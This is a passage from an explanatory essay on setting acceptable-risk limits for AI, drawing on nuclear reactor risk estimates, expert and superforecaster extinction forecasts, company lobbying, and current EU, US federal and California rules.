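Nuclear power shows what such a rule requires. In 1975 a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of reactor accidents for the US government by tracing each sequence of valve, pump and operator failures that could cause one. If a valve fails once in 100 uses, its backup fails once in 50, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 5,000 uses. Reviewers found that the study badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of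 the study's summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small leak and several human mistakes. The study had singled out this kind of accident as important, so its breakdown of risk by accident type was useful even though its total was unreliable. The commission later adopted numerical goals, including a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor.

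Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and called them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecasting tournament in 2022 supports their doubts. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument did not bring the two groups into agreement. If a regulator applied nuclear power's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to AI and spread each estimate evenly over the 78 years, AI would pass on the superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 20,000 a year, but fail on the specialists', about 1 in 2,600.

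The companies would supply much of the evidence, since they know most about their own models, but they also try to shape the rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A company can evidently warn that the risks are growing and still propose weak rules. Outsiders would therefore need to test any official estimate built on company evidence, as they tested the Pentagon's estimate in 1975.

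Officials may also not have time to wait for a reliable figure. Bengio's report calls this the "evidence dilemma," because a government that acts early may impose rules it didn't need, while one that waits may be unprepared. Weinberger's response to nuclear winter in 1985 showed how easily uncertainty about it could become a reason to change nothing. California's advisers on AI took the opposite view in 2025, writing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

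Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a compromise in 2024. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to choose which measurable AI abilities should trigger safeguards, and then base its decisions mainly on those abilities. They thought governments were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level. This seems the best use of a probability for now, because an official who has written down a limit of 1 in 10,000 must at least explain why a particular test result is consistent with it. Critics could then challenge the explanation, even if the number was little better than a guess.

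### Rules that already bind companies

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The law presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply and leaves each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 hacking incidents.

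The US federal government relies mostly on pressure. Swenson writes that Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what his administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence", the term the White House now prefers) has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop such arrangements as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

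California's law, in force since January 2026, is harder to drop. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must assess any foreseeable risk of that size, but the law does not set how unlikely such an incident must be before they may release a model.
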